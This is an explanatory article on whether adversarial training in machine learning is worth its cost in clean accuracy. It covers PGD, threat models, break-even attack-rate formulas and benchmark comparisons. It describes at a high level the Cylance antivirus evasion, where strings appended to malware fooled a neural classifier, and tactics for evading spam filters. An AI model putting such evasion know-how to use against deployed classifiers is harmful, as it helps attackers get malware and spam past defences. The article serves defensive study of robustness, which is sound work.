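# Deciding whether adversarial training is worth its cost in clean accuracy

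## What does adversarial training do, and why might one decline to use it?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters the examples to cause as much error as it can, and the model learns to respond correctly to the altered versions. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and have since tried versions of it on malware detectors, robots and language models. A model trained this way usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than one trained normally, so a developer who accepts that the method works might still decline to use it.

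### An attack on an antivirus product

In July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. They had studied how the product extracted features from files. Their post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, explains that the network relied heavily on strings (the readable text inside a file) and had a strong bias toward one video game. When they appended text from the game to malware, the product missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*.

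*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-tracking group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives slightly lower figures: about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The group judged the effort low either way, since the attacker does not have to rewrite the malware. Within days, Cylance issued a patch that, among other changes, removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, but the group expected the remaining features to leave plenty of room for similar tricks. Nobody seems to have used the bypass in a real attack, though, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, lists it as a researchers' demonstration.

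Security researchers call this an evasion attack, in which the attacker feeds crafted inputs to a deployed model. (Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) Each doctored file is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, insists in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that such an input counts whether or not it succeeds. If only successful attempts qualified, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two models. The change also doesn't have to be small. The early work on images used changes too slight for a person to see, but appending a list of strings to a program is not subtle.

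Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. Robust accuracy depends on which attack is used. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its now standard form and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their adversarially trained model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a crude one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it.

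### The training objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that make the average loss on the training examples small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. It is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on y, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Mądry and colleagues kept this scheme but let an adversary alter every input first:

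minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε, the perturbation budget, which Mądry and colleagues set at 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging change in S, so finding that change is the same problem as attacking the model. Training chooses θ to minimize the average of this loss over the training data. The label y stays fixed, so ε has to be small enough that an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

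Training against the worst case is appealing because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the largest loss anywhere in S is tiny, then no change in S fools the model. But this assurance applies only within S, and nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so the trainer uses the worst change that an attack algorithm finds. To check how much this approximation matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that the algorithm gets close to the worst case.

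The objective is also odd for anyone who expects few attacks, because it averages over attacked inputs only, as if every input came from an adversary. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), trained on the large ImageNet photo collection but attacked only half of each batch of 32 images and gave the attacked half a weight of 0.3 in the loss. The model lost less than a point of clean accuracy, but it was trained against one-step attacks and remained almost defenceless against attacks that took several steps.

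### Projected gradient descent

The usual stand-in for the maximum is an algorithm called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It exploits the fact that the calculation that tells a trainer how to adjust the weights, the gradient, can equally tell an attacker how to adjust the input. For one training image it goes like this:

1. Add a random change to every pixel, somewhere between −ε and +ε.
2. Run the image through the network and work out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
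3. Move each pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to step 2, until the attack has taken k steps.
6. Update the network's weights on the altered image, using the original, correct label.

Mądry and colleagues used k = 7 and α = 2 with their ε of 8. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, so that it may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If a higher value keeps increasing the loss, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which step 4 cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, as it may once the other pixels have moved. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly confusing name. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

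The extra computation comes from step 2. Each pass needs a full forward and backward run through the network, which is about as much work as the weight update in step 6. As Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, ordinary training does that work once per image and PGD training does it k + 1 times. Training with k = 7 should therefore take eight times as long. On CIFAR-10 they reported 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD, just under seven times as long.

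A multiple like that could be reason enough for anyone training a very large model to decline, but it can be reduced. Shafahi and colleagues computed the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass, which cut the time to 785 minutes with about the same robust accuracy. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single attack step, which takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, as the k + 1 rule implies. Together with some general tricks for fast training, this gave them a CIFAR-10 model with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. The method is fragile, since robust accuracy under PGD fell to zero when they started the single step from the unaltered image instead of a random point nearby.

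None of this recovers the lost clean accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, the fast model that matched PGD classified 86.0% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.0% for the same network without adversarial training. A developer also pays for the computing once, whereas the extra errors continue for as long as the model is in use.

### Threat models

A hardened model resists the changes in S, and someone has to decide which changes S includes. That decision is part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that without a threat model a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

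An attacker may want to cause any error at all or one particular error. Somebody trying to get through a door with face recognition, for example, needs the system to mistake them for a person with access. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can run PGD on it directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real cases fall in between. An attacker might know the network's design but not its weights, or have data much like the training data. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of knowledge and access. Access includes how many inputs the attacker may try and whether the model returns only a label or a set of probabilities. The set S contains the changes the attacker may make. For images, these are often limited by a pixel budget, while changes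 to malware must leave the program able to do its damage.

A spammer trying to get past a mail provider's trained classifier wants spam to reach the inbox and doesn't care whether the filter also misjudges honest mail. The spammer knows that some classifier reads the text, the links and the sender's details, but has never seen its weights. Anyone can open a few accounts with the provider, send messages to them and see which folder they land in. This reveals only whether each message was filtered, not a score, and the provider can limit the number of tries. The spammer can reword the message, misspell it, pad it with innocent text or put the offer in a picture, as long as the reader still understands the offer and has something to click on. A limit ε on the size of the change, as used for image pixels, doesn't describe these edits. Once one version gets through, the spammer can send it again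 and again.

This is a black-box attacker, but such attackers can still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection by training their own model to imitate it and applying what they learned from the copy to the real system. Skylight's researchers were closer to white-box attackers, since they had analysed the engine and the model itself.

A model's robustness depends a good deal on these choices. Mądry and colleagues attacked one hardened model with seven-step PGD under three assumptions about what the attacker knew. The attack cut accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% when the attacker knew the model's weights, to 64.2% when the images were crafted on a separately trained hardened copy, and to 86.0% when they were crafted on an ordinarily trained copy. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence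 works. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

### The cost on ordinary inputs

To make the spam filter harder to fool, the provider would generate disguised spam during training and teach the filter to recognise it. A filter trained to flag innocent-looking text may also flag legitimate mail, and those mistakes would affect customers who have nothing to do with spammers.

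Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results put numbers on the same pattern. Out of 10,000 ordinary images the standard model gets about 500 wrong and the model hardened with seven-step PGD about 1,275. Out of 10,000 images under a twenty-step white-box attack, the standard model gets none right and the hardened one about 4,580. So the protection is large, but it matters only on attacked inputs, and the loss of accuracy falls on all the others. If no attacker ever turns up, the developer has accepted some 775 additional errors per 10,000 inputs and received nothing in return. (The loss is not universal. Kurakin and colleagues note that on small datasets adversarial training has sometimes improved clean accuracy, and then there is little to agonise over.)

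Carlini and colleagues write that when an actual attack is very improbable and errors on adversarial inputs do little harm, "it may be unacceptable to incur *any* decrease in clean accuracy". The advice carries some weight because the paper's nine authors include Mądry, Goodfellow and Kurakin, who did much to develop adversarial training. Both conditions have to hold, however, so the advice does not settle the case of a rare attack that would be a disaster, or of constant attacks that each do little harm. Carlini and colleagues add only that the harm from an adversarial error often differs from the harm from a random one, and that the difference depends on the domain.

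In official guidance, Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have held up against strong attacks, but warn that it usually lowers clean accuracy. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because they consider that specific to each use.

Goodfellow suggests that developers compare the models on a test set that contains attacks in the proportion they expect to meet. This implies that the hardened model is the better choice when the attack rate, meaning the share of all inputs that are attacks, is above some break-even point. The choice therefore depends on the attack rate, how much clean accuracy the training loses, how much it protects against the attacks that actually come, and how many of the extra ordinary errors human reviewers would catch. It also depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of an error caused by an attacker divided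 by the cost of an ordinary one.

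## At what attack rate does adversarial training start to pay?

Adversarial training becomes worthwhile when the errors it prevents on attacked images would do more harm than the errors it adds on ordinary ones. In Shafahi and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models, hardening added about 775 errors per 10,000 ordinary images and prevented about 4,580 per 10,000 attacked ones. If 1,000 of the next 10,000 images are attacks, hardening prevents about 458 errors on those images, all of which the standard model would get wrong, but adds about 698 errors on the other 9,000. If every error is equally harmful, the developer is worse off. With 2,000 attacks, hardening prevents 916 errors and adds 620, so the developer gains. The break-even attack rate is about 14.5%.

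### Deriving the rule

Let p be the attack rate, A a model's clean accuracy and R its robust accuracy. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attacker costs c_a. With probability p an input is an attack, and the model errs on it with probability 1 − R. Otherwise the input is ordinary and the model errs with probability 1 − A. The expected cost of one input is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − A) c_n + p (1 − R) c_a

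Each model has its own A and R. Let ΔA be the clean accuracy that hardening takes away and ΔR the robust accuracy that it adds. Subtracting the hardened model's expected cost from the standard model's leaves

saving per input = p × ΔR × c_a − (1 − p) × ΔA × c_n

The hardened model is the better choice when the saving is positive. Dividing by (1 − p), by ΔR and by c_n, and writing the cost ratio for c_a / c_n, turns that condition into

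p / (1 − p) × cost ratio > ΔA / ΔR

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of attacks per ordinary input, so an attack rate of 1% means one attack for every 99 ordinary inputs. Solving for p gives

break-even attack rate = ΔA / (ΔA + cost ratio × ΔR)

With equal costs the cost ratio is 1 and the formula shrinks to ΔA / (ΔA + ΔR).

The break-even attack rate depends only on the differences in accuracy between the two models, so a fall in clean accuracy from 95% to 90% counts the same as a fall from 65% to 60%. If hardening raises clean accuracy, ΔA is negative and the hardened model is better even when nobody attacks. If hardening lowers clean accuracy and adds no robust accuracy, the hardened model is worse at every attack rate below 100%.

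### Break-even rates on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests hardened image classifiers against a common set of attacks. In April 2026, on its CIFAR-10 list for a perturbation budget of 8/255, the model from Mądry and colleagues' 2018 conference paper had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The leading model had 93.68% and 73.71%. The one standard model, listed for comparison, had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

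Compared with that standard model, Mądry and colleagues' model loses 7.64 points of clean accuracy and gains 44.04 points of robust accuracy. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally bad, it breaks even at an attack rate of 7.64 / 51.68, or 14.8%. The leader loses 1.10 points and gains 73.71, so it breaks even at 1.5%, which looks like a tenfold improvement.

But the standard model on the list is weak. The best standard classifiers reach about 99.50% on CIFAR-10. Compared with a model that good, the leader loses 5.82 points of clean accuracy, and it breaks even at an attack rate of 7.3% if the standard model gets every attacked image wrong.

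| Hardened model | Clean accuracy of the standard model | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Break-even rate, equal costs | Break-even rate, cost ratio 10 | Break-even rate, cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 94.78% | 7.64 | 44.04 | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 99.50% | 12.36 | 44.04 | 21.9% | 2.7% | 0.28% |
| Leading model | 94.78% | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
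| Leading model | 99.50% | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% | 0.78% | 0.08% |

The baseline matters this much because ΔA is a small difference between two large numbers. Raising the standard model's clean accuracy from 94.78% to 99.50% makes the leader's ΔA more than five times as large but does not change ΔR. The leader misclassifies 6.32% of ordinary images, about 1.2 times as many as the weaker baseline and more than 12 times as many as the stronger one.

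The right baseline is the model the developer would deploy if hardening were not an option. The leader is a much larger network than the listed standard model, and its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. A developer with the resources for that could also train a better standard model, so the 1.5% break-even rate is too low. RobustBench also lists two ensembles (combinations of several networks) that beat its standard model on both clean and robust accuracy, which would imply that hardening is worthwhile even with no attacks.

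Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 100 lowers the leader's break-even rate against the stronger baseline from 7.3% to 0.08%, or roughly one attack in 1,270 inputs. The rate falls by a factor of more than 90, nearly in proportion to the cost ratio, because ΔA is small next to ΔR. Years of research on hardened models lowered it by a factor of three, from 21.9% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 7.3% for the leader, measured against the same 99.50% baseline. So a developer who knows the accuracies to two decimal places but can only guess at the cost ratio has a poor estimate of the break-even rate.

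We can also fix the attack rate and solve the inequality for how harmful an error caused by an attacker must be relative to an ordinary one. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the leader is worth choosing over the 99.50% model once that ratio reaches about 7.8.

### Choosing among more than two models

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, arrived at the equal-cost rule through game theory. They define a model's correct classification rate as

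(1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy

where ρ is the share of inputs that the attacker perturbs. This is simply the model's accuracy on a test set with that share of attacks. Plotted against ρ, it is a straight line from the clean accuracy on the left to the robust accuracy on the right, and the break-even rate is where two models' lines cross.

Samsinger and colleagues estimate that adversarial training breaks even at an attack rate of about 17% for the larger of Mądry and colleagues' networks. Adversarial training cut that network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, so ΔA is 7.9 points. Its robust accuracy against the twenty-step attack was 45.8%. If the standard version gets every attacked image wrong, the break-even rate is 7.9 / 53.7, or 14.7%, and it stays below 16% even if the standard version gets three or four in a hundred right. A rate of 17% would mean that adversarial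 training raised robust accuracy by only about 39 points. Samsinger and colleagues show the robust accuracies they used only as lines on a graph, so the source of the difference isn't clear, but it is small compared with the effect of the baseline.

Their rule is not to harden a model if the share of inputs the attacker can tamper with is at or below the break-even rate. They use the share the attacker could reach, rather than the share actually attacked, because they expect attacks to be cheap and mostly unpunished, so a rational attacker would use every opportunity. They think a realistic share may be as low as 1%, which, with equal costs, would rule out every hardened model in the table above.

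The straight lines are most useful for choosing among several models, because the best model at any attack rate is the one whose line is highest there. Samsinger and colleagues used them to compare models trained with Shafahi and colleagues' fast method, which differ in m, the number of times in a row that training reuses each batch of images. The undefended model is best below an attack rate of about 10%, the m = 2 model is best from there to about 30%, and the m = 8 model is best above that. The models with m = 4 and m = 10 are never best, so a developer who considers all errors equally bad can discard them without estimating the attack rate.

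The same thing happens at the top of the leaderboard. One of the two ensembles has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, so it is less robust than the leader but more accurate on clean images. If errors on clean and attacked inputs count equally, it breaks even with the 99.50% baseline at an attack rate of 5.8%, lower than the leader's break-even rate, and it outperforms the leader until attacks make up about 27% of inputs. A developer who picks the most robust model on the list may be giving up more clean accuracy than the expected attack rate justifies.

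### Goodfellow's 7.1% and adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Goodfellow drew such lines for three ImageNet classifiers: one with no defence, one with PGD training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, and one with adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had just proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). With all errors weighted equally, the model with logit pairing overtook the undefended one at an attack rate of about 7.1%. The PGD-trained model was not the best at any attack rate, even though it had higher clean accuracy than the one with logit pairing. Goodfellow used it as an example of a tradeoff not worth making.

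A network's logits are the raw class scores it converts into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to classify both a cat picture and its attacked version as "cat", but doesn't explicitly teach it that the attacked picture resembles that particular cat. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between the two pictures' logits, so the network learns to respond to them in nearly the same way. Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing achieved 27.9% robust accuracy against white-box attacks with a budget of 16 out of 255, compared with 3.9% for their PGD-trained model and 0.7% for their standard model. Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%, a loss they considered worthwhile.

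If Goodfellow's plot uses these robust accuracies, ΔR is 27.2 points, and a break-even rate of 7.1% implies that logit pairing lowered clean accuracy by about 2.1 points.

The following month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a longer attack removed nearly all of this robustness. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, whereas the original tests had used at most ten. Under the same perturbation budget, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, as in the original tests, and 0.1% when the attacker accepted any wrong class. The standard model also scored close to zero.

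Engstrom and colleagues traced the failure to the shape of the loss around each image. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and flatter close to the original image, so PGD needed more steps to reach an adversarial example, but it still reached one. The Google researchers acknowledged the result but said they had generated the paper's figures with other models, which they had not released. Those models may have been better, but outside researchers could not check.

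*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined a different released model, fine-tuned for a smaller dataset, Tiny ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was 31.8% against a ten-step attack, but 3.6% against an attack with 400 larger steps and 100 random starting points per image. Mosbach and colleagues also trained their own models and found that logit pairing can add some robustness to adversarial training, though much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. In one comparison on Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to a model trained only on attacked images raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. By the equal-cost formula, that addition is worthwhile only if more than 95% of inputs are attacks.

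The break-even rate on ImageNet rises from 7.1% to about 78% if logit pairing's accuracy under attack is the 0.6% from Engstrom and colleagues instead of 27.9%, assuming a standard model scores zero under attack and the loss in clean accuracy is still 2.1 points. With the 0.1% figure, the rate is about 95%. If the standard model keeps the 0.7% that Kannan and colleagues measured, logit pairing gains nothing and no attack rate justifies it. These calculations combine results from models that may not be the same, but none of them supports the 7.1%. Goodfellow had warned that a smarter attack could change the tradeoff.

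When the standard model's robust accuracy is already zero, a stronger attack can only lower the hardened model's robust accuracy, which shrinks ΔR and raises the break-even rate. A break-even rate calculated from a weak test is therefore too low and makes hardening look better than it is. The error can be large for defences that need little compute. Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, which penalises large logits instead of using attacks during training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and seemed to give 70.6% robust accuracy, for a break-even rate of about 0.6%. Their strongest attack reduced robust accuracy to 5.0%, which raises the break-even rate to 7.4%.

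### Raff and colleagues' cost model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the calculation in business terms. Raff works at the security company CrowdStrike, and the paper advises most companies against building robust models. Its model has fewer quantities than the one above, because it simplifies how attacks turn out. Every attack on the standard model succeeds. The hardened model errs on attacked inputs exactly as often as on ordinary ones. Writing A for the standard model's accuracy and z for the accuracy that hardening costs, the two expected costs are equal when

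c_n (1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p (1 − A + z)

Moving the attack terms to the left and the ordinary errors to the right gives

c_a p (A − z) = c_n (1 − p) z

This is the general rule with ΔA = z and ΔR = A − z, which reduces to p = z / A when the costs are equal. In Raff and colleagues' example, a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. A hardened model is then worth building only if it loses at most 0.95 points, which leaves it at least 94.05% accurate.

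Raff and colleagues print the simplified equation as c_a p z + c_n = p (c_a A + c_n z), but the second term on the left should be c_n z. Without the z, setting c_a equal to c_n gives p = 1 / A, an attack rate above 100%. Their 2023 preprint has the same misprint, but the error doesn't affect their example, which uses the correct rule p = z / A.

Assuming that hardening stops every attack strongly favours the hardened model. For Mądry and colleagues' model and the 94.78% baseline, z / A is 8.1%, compared with 14.8% when attacks that still succeed are counted. For the leading model and the 99.50% baseline, it is 5.8% instead of 7.3%. Raff and colleagues therefore reach their advice in spite of this assumption. Their advice depends much more on the assumption that both kinds of error cost the same. They say this is unrealistic, since the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, and hardening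 can then be worthwhile.

### Adding the cost of training

The rule so far treats both models as equally expensive to build. Raff and colleagues correct this by adding a premium, D, to the hardened model's side of the equation. All the other terms are costs per prediction, so D has to be one too. If hardening adds T to the training bill and the model handles N inputs before the next training run, D is T / N. (Their printed equation also has a minus sign in front of c_a p where their first equation requires a plus. The condition they derive for equal costs, that an error must cost more than D / (pA − z), is correct.)

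In the general rule, let t be the premium per input divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Then

break-even attack rate = (ΔA + t) / (ΔA + cost ratio × ΔR)

Suppose an ordinary training run costs $10,000, seven attack steps make it eight times as expensive, and an ordinary error costs $1. Adversarial training then carries a premium of $70,000. If a model with the leader's accuracies is compared with the 99.50% baseline at equal error costs, spreading the premium over ten million inputs raises the break-even attack rate from 7.3% to 8.2%. The rate rises to 16% over one million inputs and 95% over 100,000. A company that classifies a few thousand documents a month would have trouble earning the premium back, while the premium would hardly matter to a large mail provider.

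Estimates of the extra computing differ widely. Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. In the example above, a hundredfold computing bill spread over ten million inputs would put the break-even attack rate at about 20%, and with a thousandfold bill adversarial training would not break even at any attack rate. But with the seven to ten attack steps used in most experiments above, the multiple is only about eight to eleven, and faster methods reduce it further. The higher range looks too pessimistic for the method itself, but it may be more accurate for a developer who has to retrain every quarter and wants the leader's accuracy, which also takes a huge network and 300 million synthetic images.

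Extra running costs work the same way. Samsinger and colleagues include them as the difference in the cost of classifying one input, which they note is close to zero when the standard and hardened models have the same architecture. If the hardened model has to be larger, it costs more to run, and unlike the training cost per input, this extra cost doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

### What the rule takes for granted

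A developer who doesn't know the attack rate p can compare the break-even rate with a probability-weighted average of their estimates. This works because expected cost is a straight-line function of p. For example, someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of no attacks and a 10% chance that attacks make up 5% of inputs can use 0.5%. The average is enough only for someone who cares about expected cost alone. A firm that one bad month could bankrupt should give the 5% scenario more weight.

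Goodfellow also assumes that the attack rate is the same whichever model the developer deploys, but notes that attackers may target more vulnerable models more often. If they do, the standard model faces more attacks than the hardened one would, and adversarial training becomes worthwhile at a lower attack rate than the one calculated from the formula.

The calculation also treats each attacked input as a separate draw, but an attacker who fails with one image can try another. The leading model resists 73.71% of attacks. If the attempts were independent, it would withstand five in a row about 22% of the time and ten in a row about 5% of the time. When an attacker needs only one success, as with a face-recognition door, the model stops far fewer attackers than its robust accuracy suggests, and the break-even rate is higher.

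Finally, the rule multiplies the number of errors by an average cost. It should use the average costs of the errors that hardening adds and of those it prevents, which may be quite different from the average over all the model's errors. These averages may also change as errors accumulate. In Raff and colleagues' example, with 1% attacks and a standard model that is 95% accurate, a cost ratio of 100 would justify a hardened model that is only about 47% accurate. Customers would abandon a product that was wrong more than half the time, and the cost of an ordinary error would no longer match the figure the developer had put into the formula.

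## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

On the usual image benchmarks, hardened models' clean accuracy is on average 3.5 to 29.5 points lower than that of standard models. The gap depends on the images, the attacks used in training and the standard model used for comparison. This gap is ΔA in the break-even formula, but papers on hardened models rarely report it because they mostly compare new hardened models with older ones.

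*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the gap in clean accuracy for 186 hardened models on RobustBench. The models fall into four tracks, each pairing a dataset with a limit on how much the attacker can change an image. Three tracks limit the change to each pixel, to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and to 4/255 on ImageNet. The fourth also uses CIFAR-10 but limits the total change across the image, which is a weaker attack at the size RobustBench allows.

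Bunzel used published results for the standard models instead of training them himself. He took the best and median scores from Papers with Code, a site that collects them, and the best score available by the year each hardened model came out. For the same-architecture comparison, he looked up the score of a normally trained network with the same design.

| | CIFAR-10, per-pixel limit | CIFAR-10, total limit | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
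|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Their mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Their mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 76.36% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Mean loss against the best standard model (points) | 12.01 | 7.71 | 29.47 | 17.88 |
| Against the best of the same year | 11.92 | 7.70 | 29.40 | 17.76 |
| Against the median standard model | 11.41 | 7.11 | 24.34 | 9.48 |
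| Against the same architecture, with proxies | 7.59 | 3.50 | 17.47 | 8.52 |
| Against the same architecture, exact matches only | 7.92 | 4.04 | 13.96 | 8.52 |
| Loss of the ten most robust models against the best | 5.85 | 5.70 | 21.21 | 13.06 |

(These are the figures in the paper's tables. Some of its captions contradict them. One has no hardened CIFAR-10 model above 64% clean accuracy, which is impossible if the mean is 87.49%.)

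Matching by year makes almost no difference, because standard models had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019. Using the median makes a large difference on ImageNet, but that list includes models that saw only one or a few examples per class, and its scores go down to 38.1%. Few developers would consider those models as alternatives. The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and it suggests a loss of about 8 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

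Even that comparison is rough. Bunzel found baselines for 184 of the models, but 94 of these are proxies, meaning scores from related networks. For example, he had no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, which is 70 layers deep and 16 times the usual width, so he used the 95.34% that the smaller WideResNet-40-8 scores on CIFAR-10. The larger network would probably do better, so the proxy may understate the loss. On the total-limit track, some hardened models appear to beat their baselines by up to 0.40 points, but none does once the proxies are removed.

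Bunzel seems to have used a CIFAR-10 score as the proxy for CIFAR-100 models, so the table's 17.47-point loss on CIFAR-100 is probably too high. He places a hardened CIFAR-100 model with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which puts the proxy at 95.34%, exactly the CIFAR-10 figure. The largest same-architecture loss on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline if it belongs to the WideResNet-70-16 that RobustBench lists at 60.86%. But Bunzel's own CIFAR-100 baseline for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%. The 13.96-point loss from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

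The averages also include many old models. Hardened models published in 2019 lost an average of 12.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 25.0 on ImageNet against the best standard model of the same year. For models published in 2024, the average losses were 8.1 and 13.7 points. A developer choosing today would look at the ten most robust models, which still lose 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100 against the best standard model.

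### Why accuracy falls

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some of the loss in clean accuracy may be unavoidable. They invented a classification task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

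Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single one predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it predicts the label correctly more than 99% of the time. The strong feature can't do better than 95%, so ordinary training will rely on the weak ones.

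Now an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. This can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes their average wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has clean and robust accuracies of 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can get both clean and robust accuracy close to 99% on this task. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

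To see why, suppose an input's strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. If the input hasn't been attacked, the strong feature must be wrong and the label is −1. Conflicts like this, including the mirror image, make up 5% of ordinary inputs. If an attacker has shifted the weak features, the same conflict appears whenever the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time, and the label is +1. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart. Following the strong feature in a conflict is always a mistake on ordinary inputs, so a classifier with 1% clean error can do it in at most a fifth of conflicts. Under attack it is then right on at most a fifth of 95% of inputs, or 19%.

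More training data would not help here, because the conflict is in the task itself. If all errors count equally, the classifier that uses only the strong feature breaks even at an attack rate of about 5%, which is how often that feature is wrong.

Real photographs may contain weak features of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker can make. Useful but brittle features would be patterns that correlate with cats in the data, but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse.

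Their main experiment goes as follows:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that a standard model classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the image "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new model on these images, which all look mislabelled.
5. Test the new model on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

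The new model does well on ordinary test images. It can't have learned this from the visible dogs, which are labeled as cats, so the small changes to the images must carry information that helps identify real cats. On this account, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it stops the network from using such information.

This doesn't cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks on brittle features from adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one particular trained network. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and checked whether the altered image also changed the copies' answers. If it did, the attack had probably used a feature of the data, because all the copies learn those features. On a standard model, attacks with very small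 budgets often exploited bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly exploited features.

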